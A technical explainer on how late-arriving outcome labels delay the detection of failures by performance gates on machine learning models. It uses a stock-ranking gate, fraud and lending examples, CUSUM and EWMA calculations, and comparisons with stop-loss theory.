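# Detection delay in model performance gates when outcome labels arrive late

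## What a performance gate is and why its labels come late

A performance gate is a rule that lets a machine learning model act only while a measure of its recent accuracy stays above a threshold. When accuracy falls too low, the gate closes and a safer fallback takes over. For example, a trading strategy holds cash, or a lender passes applications to human underwriters. Gates are one form of model monitoring, which is needed because a model learns from past data while the conditions that produced those data keep changing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a deployed model's predictions grow less reliable, "often without any explicit signal that this is occurring".

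A model's accuracy can't be measured until the outcomes it predicted are known. When a bank grants a loan, for example, nobody knows yet whether the borrower will repay. Researchers call the true outcome a label, and the time between a prediction and its label is the label delay, often written τ. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, call this delay "verification latency" and define it as the time from when the input becomes available to when its label does. A label has matured when the outcome is complete and can be used to score the prediction. Any accuracy figure available today therefore describes predictions that are at least τ old, and the model may have stopped working since they were made.

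### One day's predictions, from score to gate

In *When Alpha Breaks*, Sanderink (2026) built a simple gate for a model that ranks up to 100 US shares with some exposure to artificial intelligence.

On day 0 the model uses past price movements, volatility and trading volume to score every share on its expected return over the next 20 trading days, relative to a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. In the simulated portfolio, the strategy buys the ten shares with the highest scores and sells short the ten with the lowest, betting that those will do worse. The ranking can't be checked against actual returns until the 20 days have passed.

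On day 20 the returns are complete, and the system computes the RankIC, the rank correlation between a model's scores for a set of stocks on one day and their later returns. It is 1 when the two rankings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For n stocks without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a stock's two ranks. If a model ranks four stocks A, B, C, D and their returns rank them A, B, D, C, the RankIC is 0.8. Real values are far smaller. Sanderink's model averaged 0.072 in 2016–2023, when the simulated portfolio was very profitable, and 0.010 from 2024 on.

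One day's RankIC is noisy, so the system smooths it with an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), in which an observation's weight halves over a fixed period called the half-life. Each new average is α times the old one plus (1 − α) times the latest value. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) uses an α of 0.9 in an example, so the newest outcome has a weight of 0.1 and each update reduces the weight of older outcomes by a tenth. Sanderink's half-life of 30 trading days corresponds to an α of about 0.977, which gives the newest RankIC a weight of about 0.023.

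The last step uses this average to decide whether to trade. Sanderink standardises it, subtracts two smaller terms that need no labels (drift in the inputs and scores, and disagreement with a second model, each with a weight of 0.3) and maps the result to a health index between 0 and 1. The gate value is a rescaled version of this index. The strategy trades while the gate value is at least 0.2, which corresponds to a health index of 0.38, and otherwise holds cash. The ranking from day 0 first affects the gate on day 20, when the model has already issued twenty more rankings whose labels have not matured.

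### How long the wait is

Twenty trading days is a moderate delay. Advertisers want to know whether an ad leads to a purchase or other desired action (a conversion), which may come days or weeks after the click. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) counts a click on the video platform Kwai as having no conversion only after 30 days without one.

A fraudulent card payment can be labeled as fraud only after somebody notices it. In the dispute process described in Visa's June 2024 guidelines for merchants, the cardholder complains to a bank, the bank sends the dispute to the merchant's card processor, the processor forwards it to the merchant, and the merchant either pays or contests it with documents. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*, documentation for dispute-handling software, lists a time limit of 120 calendar days for each of Visa's five fraud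 conditions. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the whole wait for a fraud label at 30 to 180 days, and the wait in consumer credit, where the loan has to run its course, at 12 to 36 months. Solozobov presents these ranges as normal operating conditions, not as measurements from one data set, but the Visa limit falls within the range for fraud.

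| Use | What settles the label | Label delay τ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad conversions | A purchase or other action, or the end of the window | Up to 30 days (Kwai) | Li and colleagues |
| 20-day stock forecasts | The share's return relative to a benchmark | 20 trading days, about a month | Sanderink |
| Card fraud | A dispute, chargeback or investigation | 30 to 180 days | Solozobov |
| Consumer loans | Repayment or default | 12 to 36 months | Solozobov |

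Labels within one row can mature at different speeds. A purchase settles an ad's label at once, but if there is no purchase, the label is settled only when the window closes. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) builds this asymmetry into its definition of maturity. Similarly, a complaint marks a payment as suspect the day it arrives, but an honest payment can be labelled only after months without a complaint. Accuracy computed from the labels received so far is therefore based on a sample with too many conversions or too many frauds. Waiting the full τ or correcting for the imbalance fixes this. Stock forecasts don't have this problem because all the labels for one day mature together.

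Some labels never arrive. Gomes and colleagues sort data streams into four settings, according to whether labels come immediately or late and whether all of them come or only some, and they find the combination of late and incomplete labels the least explored. Lending falls into that setting, since a lender learns the outcome only for the applicants it accepts, as Prati and de Faria point out. Missing labels matter when deciding whether to reopen a gate. Shares have a market price whether or not the strategy holds them, so a ranker's RankIC can still be computed while the ranker is idle. But a lender that stops lending cuts off its supply of new labels, and will need evidence from elsewhere, perhaps a small trial group, that the model works again.

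### Regime failure, covariate shift and concept shift

A performance gate is meant to detect regime failure, a period in which a model that used to work stops working across most of its predictions at once. It is not suited to catching single mistakes, since even a good ranker misplaces many shares every day. For example, if a ranker has learned that recent winners go on winning, and investors then abandon one group of technology companies for another, the recent winners fall together and the whole ranking is wrong. Sanderink attributes the weak results of 2024, when RankIC averaged −0.013 between March and July, to this kind of rotation.

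Two kinds of change can cause a model to fail, and they show up differently in the data. Sadeghian and colleagues write X for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome. In covariate shift, the distribution of X changes but the way Y depends on X stays the same. For example, a lender that starts advertising to students will receive more applications from people with short credit histories, but applicants with a given history will repay as often as they did last year. The model's predictions for the new applicants may be good or bad, depending on how many similar people were in its training data.

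In concept shift, the way Y depends on X changes. Suppose rents rise sharply and the application form does not ask about rent. Applicants report the same incomes and debts as last year, but they have less money left over and more of them default. In the strict form, the inputs look the same as before, so a monitor of inputs and scores cannot detect the change. Many real episodes mix the two kinds of shift. Much of the literature uses "drift" for "shift".

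Accuracy can also change even if the model recognises each class as well as before. Prati and de Faria warn that it depends on how common each class is. For example, a fraud model that recognises honest payments better than fraudulent ones loses accuracy when fraud becomes more common. Whether the gate should close in that case depends on what the operator wants to protect.

### Slow responses, late labels and late alarms

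A monitoring system can be slow because its labels arrive late, even when its computation is fast. In the advertising system that Li and colleagues describe, a prediction takes 36 milliseconds and the conversion window lasts 30 days, about 72 million times as long. Faster hardware would not make the labels arrive sooner.

Detection latency, the time from the start of a failure to the alarm, is longer than the label delay because it also includes the time that bad results need to pull the average below its threshold. In March 2024, according to Sanderink, the model's RankIC was already −0.112, but the health index was 0.495, well above the 0.38 needed for trading, so the gate did not prevent the March losses. The gate value fell to 0.122 in April and was close to zero by May. Monthly figures are too coarse to identify the day of the alarm, but they show that it came after the failure began.

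An operator can bring the alarm forward without changing the labels by choosing a shorter half-life or a stricter threshold. This raises the false-alarm rate, which is how often a monitor signals a failure when there is none. According to Sanderink's published counts, the test period had 1,464 good days, meaning days with a RankIC above zero, and the gate was closed on 527 of them, or 36 per cent. It was also closed on 520 of the 754 bad days, or 69 per cent. Counting by the day slightly overstates the false-alarm rate, because a failing model still has some good days.

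Those percentages are for one threshold, while AUROC summarises a signal over all thresholds. It is the chance that the signal ranks a random bad case above a random good one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sanderink's health index reaches 0.721, with low health counting as the warning. A rule built on the VIX, a measure of how much volatility investors expect in US shares, reaches 0.449, slightly worse than guessing. AUROC does not measure detection delay, because it compares days in pairs and ignores their order. A signal that misses the first month of a long failure and catches the next four months can still score well. In a follow-up paper, *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), Sanderink calls the 0.721 "a persistence measurement, not a standalone economic proof".

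### Three families of monitor

Sadeghian and colleagues describe label delay as two clocks. Anything that requires labels can be current only up to t − τ, where t is the present and τ is the label delay, while anything that requires only inputs can be current up to t. Monitors differ in which clock they use, and one family falls between the two.

Monitors that use matured labels, such as the performance gate and the classical detectors that track a model's error rate, measure the quantity the operator cares about, but they measure it late. Live trials have the same delay. When Li and colleagues tested their new model on a tenth of Kwai's traffic for eight days, they computed the results only after every click in the test had passed its 30-day window.

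A partial outcome is an early, incomplete version of the final one, such as a 5-day return for a 20-day forecast. In the follow-up paper, Sanderink computes a RankIC from such early returns and passes it to a CUSUM, a running sum of shortfalls from the expected level that raises an alarm when it crosses a boundary. Partial outcomes contain information about what really happened, but it can be ambiguous. For advertising, Li and colleagues write the share of clicks that convert within a short window as the share that will convert within the long window, multiplied by the fraction of those conversions that arrive early. Three conversions per hundred clicks on the first day could mean that six will come in all and half came early, or that ten will come and 30 per cent came early. A fall in the early count may therefore mean that fewer people will buy or that buyers are taking longer.

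The remaining family uses only inputs and scores, so it does not have to wait for labels. Its best-known method tracks score-distribution drift, a change in the distribution of the model's outputs. Financial firms often measure this drift with the Population Stability Index, which compares the share of scores in each band with the share in a reference period; *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives 0.2 as the typical threshold for a significant shift. Other monitors compare two models and treat growing disagreement as a warning. Others estimate accuracy from the model's stated confidence. This works when a model that reports 80 per cent confidence is right 80 per cent of the time, but concept shift can break that correspondence. Solozobov adds operational traces such as rejection rates and the volume of manual reviews.

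### What different kinds of evidence can show

Evidence about these monitors comes from theory, controlled experiments, historical replays and records of deployed systems. Theory can establish what must happen under stated assumptions, including what no monitor of a given type could do, but not how often real failures meet those assumptions. In a controlled experiment, the researcher plants the failure and knows the day it began, so detection latency can be measured exactly. For instance, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) compares labels that arrive at once with labels a week, a month and a year late. However, the failure has whatever shape its designer gave it. A historical replay runs a model and its monitor over past data, using at each date only what was available then. Its failures are real but few, and somebody has to decide afterwards when each one started. Overlapping data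 can also reduce the amount of independent evidence. Sanderink counts the 2,218 days of the stock replay as only about 111 independent observations because 20-day returns overlap, and reports no live validation. Records of deployed systems include what replays leave out, such as staff overriding an alarm, and show the practical consequences of a failure. They seldom show what would have happened with a different monitor, unless the operator ran a comparison group as Kwai did, and companies choose which of their failures to publish.

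## Detection time in theory

Detection latency has three parts: the label delay, the time it takes to gather enough evidence, and the time until the next decision. For Sanderink's stock ranker, the label delay is 20 trading days. The monitor then needs enough poor outcomes to distinguish a failure from an ordinary bad spell. The alarm has no effect until the operator next acts. Sanderink's simulated portfolio rebalances every 20 trading days, so an alarm one day after a rebalancing changes nothing for another 19. A gate that can close on any day removes most of this wait.

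A fixed label delay, τ, adds to the detection time only once, however many labels the monitor needs. Suppose the model makes one forecast a day and each label arrives 20 days later. If the failure starts on day 1, the first label for a failing forecast arrives on day 21, and another arrives each day after that. The monitor receives the same sequence as with instant labels, but 20 days later. The detection time is therefore the evidence time calculated for instant labels, plus τ.

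### How CUSUM adds up evidence

The statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954. In its standard form it compares two descriptions of the data, one for a healthy model and one for a failed model, and works in three steps:

1. Score the new observation. The score Z is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the observation is if the model has failed, divided by how probable it is if the model is healthy. A positive score favours failure.
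2. Add the score to the running sum W, and reset the sum to zero if it has become negative. In symbols, W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + Z(n)).
3. Raise the alarm if W has reached a fixed threshold.

The reset in step 2 matters because healthy observations have negative scores on average. Without it, the sum would fall far below zero over a good year, and the alarm for a later failure would be delayed while the sum climbed back.

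For the stock ranker, take a RankIC that varies around 0.072 when the model is healthy and around −0.112, its level in March 2024, when it fails. Sanderink reports that the healthy mean is 0.389 times the standard deviation, which puts the standard deviation at about 0.185. If RankIC follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both states, the score is 5.38 × (−0.020 − RankIC), where −0.020 is the midpoint between the two levels. Five invented days show how the sum moves:

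| Day | RankIC | Score Z | Running sum W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.15 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.30 | +1.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +1.0 | 2.8 |

The good result on day 4 lowers the sum but does not cancel the two bad days before it. The sum is still well below the alarm threshold of 6.9 (explained in the next calculation).

### The shortest possible wait

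A low threshold gives fast alarms and many false ones. To compare monitors fairly, statisticians fix the mean time between false alarms, written γ, and ask how short the delay can then be. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, review the answer that Gary Lorden gave in 1971. He measured the expected delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable run of observations. For CUSUM this means that the sum is at zero when the failure starts. Lorden proved that, as γ grows, no monitor can have a worst-case delay much below

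ln(γ) / D observations,

and that CUSUM with a threshold of ln(γ) reaches this limit. Fifteen years later George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every γ, if its threshold is set so that false alarms come exactly γ apart on average.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between failed and healthy behaviour, which is the average score of an observation after the failure begins. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence, measured in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Each observation supplies D nats on average, and the monitor must collect ln(γ) nats before it can stop. The paper is about detecting when a language model starts to make things up. It estimates 3.5 nats per token (a word or part of a word), so with one false alarm per 100 tokens the limit is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

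Evidence accumulates much more slowly for stock rankings. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, D is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². With σ = 0.185, a fall in RankIC from 0.072 to −0.112 gives 0.184² / (2 × 0.185²), or 0.49 nats a day. Limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 trading days, about four years, requires ln(1,000) = 6.9 nats. The monitor therefore needs about 14 independent observations. With the label delay, the alarm comes about 34 trading days after the failure starts.

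A milder failure takes far longer to detect. Between March and July 2024, the RankIC averaged −0.013, which is 0.085 below the healthy level. At that level, evidence builds up at only 0.11 nats a day, so the monitor needs about 65 independent observations. Collecting them takes more than three times as long as the label delay, so most of the wait would remain even if labels arrived instantly.

D depends on the square of the fall, so a fall half as large takes four times as long to confirm. The false-alarm limit affects the delay less because the delay depends on its logarithm. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 5 observations to the delay for the severe failure and 22 for the mild one.

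These figures are approximations, because Lorden's limit becomes exact only as γ grows very large. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) found a constant gap between the formula and CUSUM's true delay in autocorrelated data. At γ = 1,000 the gap is large. A threshold of 6.9 is stricter than necessary. By the statistician David Siegmund's more accurate approximation, false alarms would come about 6,400 observations apart in the severe case and 16,000 apart in the mild one. Lowering the threshold until they come 1,000 observations apart cuts the average wait from 14 observations to about 11 in the severe case, and from 65 to about 35 in the mild one. The mild failure still takes longer to confirm than its labels take to mature.

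The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, rather than CUSUM, is optimal when the change comes long after monitoring began, following many false alarms. That fits a gate that has run for years. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) compared the two procedures in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. For a change in the mean of normal data, they differed significantly only when the change was small.

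### What the operator does not know

The calculation so far assumes that we know how the failed model will behave. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether RankIC will fall to −0.112 or to −0.013. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, study monitors that estimate the failed level from the data. Their simulations show that estimating this level lengthens the delay, and that estimating the healthy level as well lengthens it further. A long healthy record is therefore worth having before a gate goes live.

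They also define latency more strictly, as a delay that the monitor exceeds only with a small chosen probability. When the average delay is 14 observations, some delays can still be much longer. For the ranker's severe failure, with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm within 1,000 observations and a 10 per cent chance of late detection, their formula guarantees an alarm within about 102 observations. This limit is cautious, and the delays in their simulations were shorter than the formula guaranteed.

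### Many labels a day, or few

The split of the total wait between label delay and gathering evidence depends on how many labels arrive each day. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, with an error rate of p₀ before the change and p₁ after it, the average evidence per label is D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)). Suppose a fraud model receives 10,000 labels a day and its error rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent. Each label then provides about 0.001 nats on average. If the monitor is allowed one false alarm in 1,000 days, or ten million labels, it needs ln(10⁷) ≈ 16.1 nats. That takes about 16,000 independent labels, which arrive in less than two days. If fraud labels take 30 to 180 days to mature, almost the whole wait is label delay, and a better statistical test would save hardly any time.

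Missing labels lengthen the detection delay. *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) derives a limit of the same form for measurements sent over an unreliable connection, replacing D with the average information in each arriving packet. If half of a model's labels go missing at random, detection requires the same number of labels, but they take about twice as long to arrive.

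### Why overlapping labels slow detection

The stock ranker produces one label a day, but these labels are far from independent. The 20-day returns starting on Monday and Tuesday share 19 days. One bad week therefore lowers many labels in a row, and a monitor that treats them as independent evidence counts the same week many times.

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that Lorden's formula also holds in the limit for dependent data if the average evidence per observation converges to a constant. That constant replaces D in the formula, and it is much smaller than D when labels overlap.

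Sanderink counts one independent observation per 20 trading days. By that count, the 284 days from 2024 on contain about 14 observations, and a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 trading days becomes one per 50 observations. Siegmund's approximation then gives an average wait of about 5 observations, or 100 trading days, for the severe failure and about 12 observations, or 240 trading days, for the mild one.

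The table gives the average number of trading days from the start of the failure to the alarm, including the label delay. The averages assume that one false alarm is allowed per 1,000 trading days.

| Calculation | RankIC falls to −0.112 | RankIC falls to −0.013 |
|---|---|---|
| ln(γ)/D, independent daily labels | 34 | 85 |
| Siegmund's approximation, independent daily labels | 31 | 55 |
| Siegmund's approximation, one independent label per 20 days | About 100 | About 240 |

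The last row is the most realistic for this ranker because its inputs, such as past price movements and volatility, change slowly. If a model's ranking changed completely every day, the same returns would provide more independent evidence, and the wait would lie between the last two rows.

March to July 2024 had about 105 trading days, and a monitor with so few false alarms would typically have needed more than twice that long to confirm a failure of that average depth. Sanderink's gate closed in the second month, but it was also closed on 36 per cent of good days over the whole test period. When evidence arrives this slowly, a gate can react within two months only if it also produces many false alarms. The next section covers the further problems raised by failures that end before the alarm.

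### A moving average after a lasting failure

Sanderink's gate relies mainly on an EWMA, which has no reset like CUSUM's, so good results from before the failure keep the average up. For example, a simplified gate might close when the EWMA of matured RankICs falls below zero. In this example, the EWMA has a half-life of 30 trading days and starts at 0.072, and the model's RankIC is −0.112 every day from day 1.

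For the first 20 days only healthy labels mature, and the average stays at 0.072. After that, with k bad labels in, it equals

−0.112 + 0.184 × 2^(−k/30).

By day 30, ten bad labels have arrived and the average is 0.034. The average crosses zero on day 42, when the 22nd bad label arrives. By then the model has been failing for two months of trading, and nearly half of the delay comes from waiting for labels to mature.

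The half-life affects only the part of the wait that follows the label delay. The table's last column shows the standard deviation of the average around its true level when labels are independent.

| Half-life | Closes after a fall to −0.112 | Closes after a fall to −0.013 | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Day 28 | Day 48 | 0.034 |
| 30 days | Day 42 | Day 102 | 0.020 |
| 60 days | Day 63 | Day 183 | 0.014 |

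The noise figures use Prati and de Faria's formula for the effective sample size of an EWMA, (1 + α)/(1 − α), where α is the weight on the old average. With a half-life of 30 days, the effective sample size is about 87 observations. A noise standard deviation of 0.020 would make false alarms rare, since the healthy average of 0.072 is more than three standard deviations above zero.

Overlap between labels removes most of that safety margin. If the correlation between two labels equals the share of days they have in common, the noise at a 30-day half-life rises from 0.020 to about 0.083. Zero is then less than one standard deviation below the healthy average, and the gate would be closed on roughly a fifth of days when nothing was wrong. Lowering the threshold would prevent many of these closures but delay the response to real failures.

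A threshold of zero also misses some failures altogether. From 2024 on, the ranker's RankIC averaged 0.010, about a seventh of its earlier level. An average that settles at 0.010 crosses zero only by chance. CUSUM suits this case better because it compares results with the healthy level, so it can accumulate evidence of a failure even while RankIC is still positive.

### Outcomes that straddle the break

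The EWMA example assumed that every label stays healthy until day 20 and that the next one is fully bad. When outcomes are cumulative, labels worsen gradually, starting before the full delay has passed. For example, a forecast made 15 trading days before the failure began has a 20-day return that covers 15 healthy days and 5 bad ones. Its label matures on day 5 of the failure and is already worse than usual.

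The effect on the gate is easy to estimate if each day contributes equally to the RankIC. The label that matures on day 1 of the failure then contains one bad day out of 20, the label on day 10 contains ten, and the label on day 20 contains only bad days. The average with a half-life of 30 days crosses zero on day 32, ten days sooner than in the simpler calculation. Equal contribution is a rough assumption, because RankIC depends on the order of returns, not their size, and one day of extreme returns can determine the order for a month.

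A loan can also span a break. If rents jump eleven months after a bank grants a one-year loan, the borrower may still default in the last month. The default counts against a prediction the model made under the old conditions, so a monitor that sorts results by prediction date will place the start of the failure almost a year too early. This mostly helps detection, because evidence of the failure arrives sooner, but it also makes it harder to tell which of the model's decisions were wrong when it made them.

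An outcome helps in this way only if it can still change after the break. An advertiser with a one-day conversion window gets no early warning from week-old clicks, because their labels are already final.

### Outcomes that arrive at different times

The first fraud labels to arrive are not a fair sample, but waiting for the slowest ones wastes information.

Suppose a bank approves 10,000 payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent, and half of the victims complain within 30 days. After 30 days, the bank knows about 50 of the frauds from any one day and has not confirmed any payment as legitimate. If it uses only the labels it has, it calculates a fraud rate of 100 per cent. If it counts every payment without a complaint as legitimate, it calculates a rate of 0.5 per cent, half the true rate.

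The bank can avoid both errors by comparing the 30-day count for recent payments with the 30-day counts for payments made when the model was working well. If the number of frauds then doubles to 200 a day, the 30-day count rises from about 50 to about 100. When frauds occur independently, the count for a single day's payments is enough to detect a change this large, so the bank learns of it after 30 days without waiting for the remaining complaints.

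As with early ad conversions, though, the number of early complaints depends on how quickly customers complain as well as on how much fraud occurs. If criminals move to customers who seldom check their statements, complaints arrive later, and the early count can fall even if fraud is rising.

Some labels arrive early because the model's alerts prompt investigations. When a fraud model flags a payment, an investigator can check it within days, while labels for most other payments depend on later customer reports. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that this feedback needs careful handling when fraud patterns are changing. Investigated alerts show how many of the model's warnings were justified, but they give no information about the frauds it missed. If criminals find a method that the model does not recognise, the alerts can look as accurate as before until the first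 victims complain.

Another remedy is to estimate the missing labels. Prati and de Faria count each pending case by the model's own probabilities until its label arrives, so a payment with a predicted 3 per cent chance of fraud counts as 0.03 of a fraud and 0.97 of a legitimate payment. This removes the bias towards early complaints if the probabilities are accurate, but any error in them carries over into the estimate. Under concept shift, the probabilities are likely to be outdated and wrong, and using them can hide the model's failure until enough real labels replace them.

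## The cost of brief failures in theory

If a model fails and recovers before its labels mature, a performance gate can make the outcome worse. The alarm comes during the recovery, so the operator takes all the losses and then misses good days. Sanderink identifies this weakness in the stock-ranking gate, which, after a single bad month, may close too late to prevent the damage and then miss the rebound.

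### A 20-day failure, day by day

This example uses the moving-average gate from the previous section, with the same 20-day label delay, 30-day half-life and starting average of 0.072, but the failure is short. Rankings made on days 1 to 20 have a RankIC of −0.112, and all earlier and later ones have 0.072, with no random variation.

| Day | RankIC of that day's ranking | Label that matures | Average | Gate at 0.03 |
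|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.112 | Day −19 (good) | 0.072 | Open |
| 20 | −0.112 | Day 0 (good) | 0.072 | Open |
| 21 | 0.072 | Day 1 (bad) | 0.068 | Open |
| 31 | 0.072 | Day 11 (bad) | 0.031 | Open |
| 32 | 0.072 | Day 12 (bad) | 0.027 | Closed |
| 40 | 0.072 | Day 20 (bad) | 0.004 | Closed |
| 41 | 0.072 | Day 21 (good) | 0.005 | Closed |
| 60 | 0.072 | Day 40 (good) | 0.029 | Closed |
| 61 | 0.072 | Day 41 (good) | 0.030 | Open |

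The average starts to fall only on day 21, when the model is working again, and reaches its lowest point, 0.004, on day 40.

A gate with a threshold of zero never closes, so it has no effect. A gate with a threshold of 0.03 closes on day 32 and reopens on day 61, though the model is healthy on all 29 days that the gate is closed.

If we count each ranking's RankIC as the profit from trading on it and assume that cash earns nothing, the 20 bad rankings lose 2.24 in total. The 29 rankings that the gate blocks would have earned 2.09, so the gate nearly doubles the cost of the failure. Over the first 60 days, the strategy earns 0.64 without a gate and loses 1.45 with one.

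This count assumes that the gate only blocks new positions and lets existing ones run for their full 20 days. Selling everything on day 32 would be worse. If positions earn their returns evenly over time, the sale avoids a further loss of 0.20 on positions opened during the failure but gives up 0.55 on positions opened after it.

### The break-even condition

No threshold or half-life would have helped here, because the first bad label matures on day 21, when the failure is already over. A gate that relies only on matured labels can't avoid any part of a failure that lasts no longer than the label delay.

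For longer failures, the result depends on five quantities. Let L be the length of the failure in days, ℓ the loss per bad day and g the gain per good day. Let c be the number of bad days before the gate closes, and r the number of good days it misses after the model recovers. The gate avoids L − c bad days and gives up r good ones, so it pays only if

(L − c) × ℓ > r × g, or equivalently L > c + r × g/ℓ.

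Even a gate that reads matured labels perfectly, closing on the first bad one and reopening on the first good one, allows trading on 20 bad days and blocks it on 20 good ones. With ℓ = 0.112 and g = 0.072, a failure must last at least 33 days for the gate to do better than no gate.

In the example, a failure must last 80 trading days, or nearly four months, for the gate to break even. The gate trades through 31 bad days before it closes. After an 80-day failure, it also misses 76 good days, because old bad labels keep the average low after the model recovers. The worst case is a failure of 31 days, which ends the day before the gate closes. The gate then avoids no losses and misses 54 good days, which costs more than the failure did.

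The same condition has a simpler form that also covers false alarms. Over any period, closing pays if the share of closed days on which the model is failing is greater than

g / (g + ℓ).

For the severe failure this is 0.072/0.184, or 39 per cent. For a mild failure with a RankIC of −0.013 it is 85 per cent, because a bad day loses much less than a good day earns. If RankIC falls only to 0.010, the average from 2024 on, no gate can raise returns on these assumptions, since even the weakened model earns more than cash. That would change if trading costs used up the remaining profit.

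### Old failures as predictors of new ones

Closing the gate because a label shows a failure τ days ago is justified only if that failure makes a failure today likely enough, which depends on how long failures last.

Suppose a healthy model has a chance s of starting to fail on any day, and a failing model has a chance q of recovering. In the long run it fails on a share b = s/(s + q) of days. If it was failing d days ago, the chance that it is failing today is

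b + (1 − b)(1 − s − q)^d.

If healthy periods average 250 trading days and failures average 20, there is about a 38 per cent chance that a model that was failing 20 days ago is also failing today. This is just under the 39 per cent needed to justify closing the gate for the severe failure, so even an operator who knew for certain about the earlier failure should leave the gate open. If failures average 60 days, the chance rises to 72 per cent, which justifies closing the gate for the severe failure but not for the mild one.

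The chance that a failure is still under way when a bad label arrives depends on the spread of failure lengths as well as the average. In this model, some failures last much longer than 20 days, and those are the ones worth closing the gate for. If every failure lasted exactly 20 days, each bad label would arrive after its failure had ended, and the chance would be close to zero.

Whether a delay of 20 days is long or short therefore depends on how long the failure lasts. Awad and Sengar (2026) treat delay similarly in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, which reports experiments on a different problem, learning from data with few examples of one class. They divide the label delay by the length of the period over which the data change, and test ratios of 0.25, 1 and 2. They reason that what a learner knows is still valid if labels arrive well within that period, but out of date if they arrive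 after it.

Sanderink's results suggest that, for the stock ranker, old failures predict new ones poorly. The health index has an AUROC of 0.721 against RankICs that have just matured, but only 0.523, barely better than guessing, against the RankIC of the ranking issued on the same day. Sanderink describes the gate as a control for whole regimes, not a daily forecaster. But when the gate closes, it blocks that day's ranking, so the lower AUROC is more relevant to deciding whether to trade.

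### What stop-loss theory adds

Investors face a similar decision when they use stop-loss rules, under which they sell a holding after it has lost a set amount. *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?* (Kaminski and Lo, 2014) analyses a rule that moves a whole portfolio into a safe asset when the portfolio's cumulative return over a set number of periods falls below a limit. The rule buys the portfolio back after a single period with a high enough return.

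They measure the rule's value by its stopping premium, the expected return with the rule minus the expected return without it. The two differ only while the investor is out of the portfolio, so the premium equals

p × (r_f − E[r | out]),

where p is the share of time spent out, r_f is the return on the safe asset, and E[r | out] is the average return the portfolio would have earned in that time. The size of the loss that triggered the sale does not appear in the formula, because by then the investor has already taken it. The rule's value depends entirely on what happens afterwards.

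If returns follow a random walk, past losses give no information about future returns. When the portfolio has a higher expected return than the safe asset, the investor gives up that difference while out of the portfolio, so the stopping premium is always negative.

The rule can help if returns persist. Kaminski and Lo model persistence by letting a fraction ρ of each period's deviation from the average carry over to the next. For reasonable settings of the rule, the premium is positive if ρ is at least as large as the portfolio's Sharpe ratio over the same period, which is its average return above the safe asset divided by the standard deviation of returns. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is about 0.29 a month, so monthly returns would need a ρ of at least 0.29. If ρ is negative, returns tend to reverse, and the rule sells just before the recovery.

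Kaminski and Lo also study a portfolio that switches between a good regime, with average return μ₁, and a bad one, with average return μ₂. The rule pays if the share of time out that falls in the bad regime is at least

(μ₁ − r_f) / (μ₁ − μ₂).

With a safe return of zero, μ₁ = g and μ₂ = −ℓ, this reduces to the gate's condition, g/(g + ℓ). They estimate that US share-index futures between 1993 and 2011 had a good regime returning +22.3 per cent a year and a bad one returning −39.0 per cent. Their safe asset, Treasury futures, returned about 1.2 per cent a year, so at least 34 per cent of the time a stop-loss rule spent out of the market would have had to fall in the bad regime.

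In their tests on the same futures, rules applied to daily or weekly data mostly lowered returns, while some applied to monthly or longer data raised them. One setting increased the annual return by 1.5 percentage points and cut volatility by 5. *Dynamic trading and behavioral finance* (2016), an MIT thesis supervised by Lo, found that tight stop-loss rules on individual US shares tended to do worse than holding the shares, because of the cost of trading too much.

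Some strategies do fail for long stretches. Daniel and Moskowitz (2014) found in *Momentum Crashes* that strategies that buy recent winners and sell recent losers occasionally suffer persistent strings of losses, mostly after market declines and when volatility is high. Adjusting positions to forecasts of the strategy's return and risk roughly doubled its Sharpe ratio. Failures like these last long enough for a gate to be useful, although the forecasts, unlike a gate, did not have to wait for labels.

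### Where the comparison with a gate fails

The main result of stop-loss theory also applies to gates. Closing a gate after bad results helps only if bad results continue. Gates differ from stop-losses in three important ways.

A stop-loss rule can use yesterday's price, while a gate uses predictions that are at least τ days old. In Kaminski and Lo's model, the persistence left after 20 days is ρ²⁰ instead of ρ. Sanderink puts the correlation between one day's RankIC and the next at about 0.87, much of it due to overlapping returns. That is well above 0.389, the ranker's equivalent of a daily Sharpe ratio, so it would be enough for a rule with a one-day lag. After 20 days, only 0.06 is left. Persistence above the Sharpe ratio is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, so falling short of it does not prove that a gate must lose.

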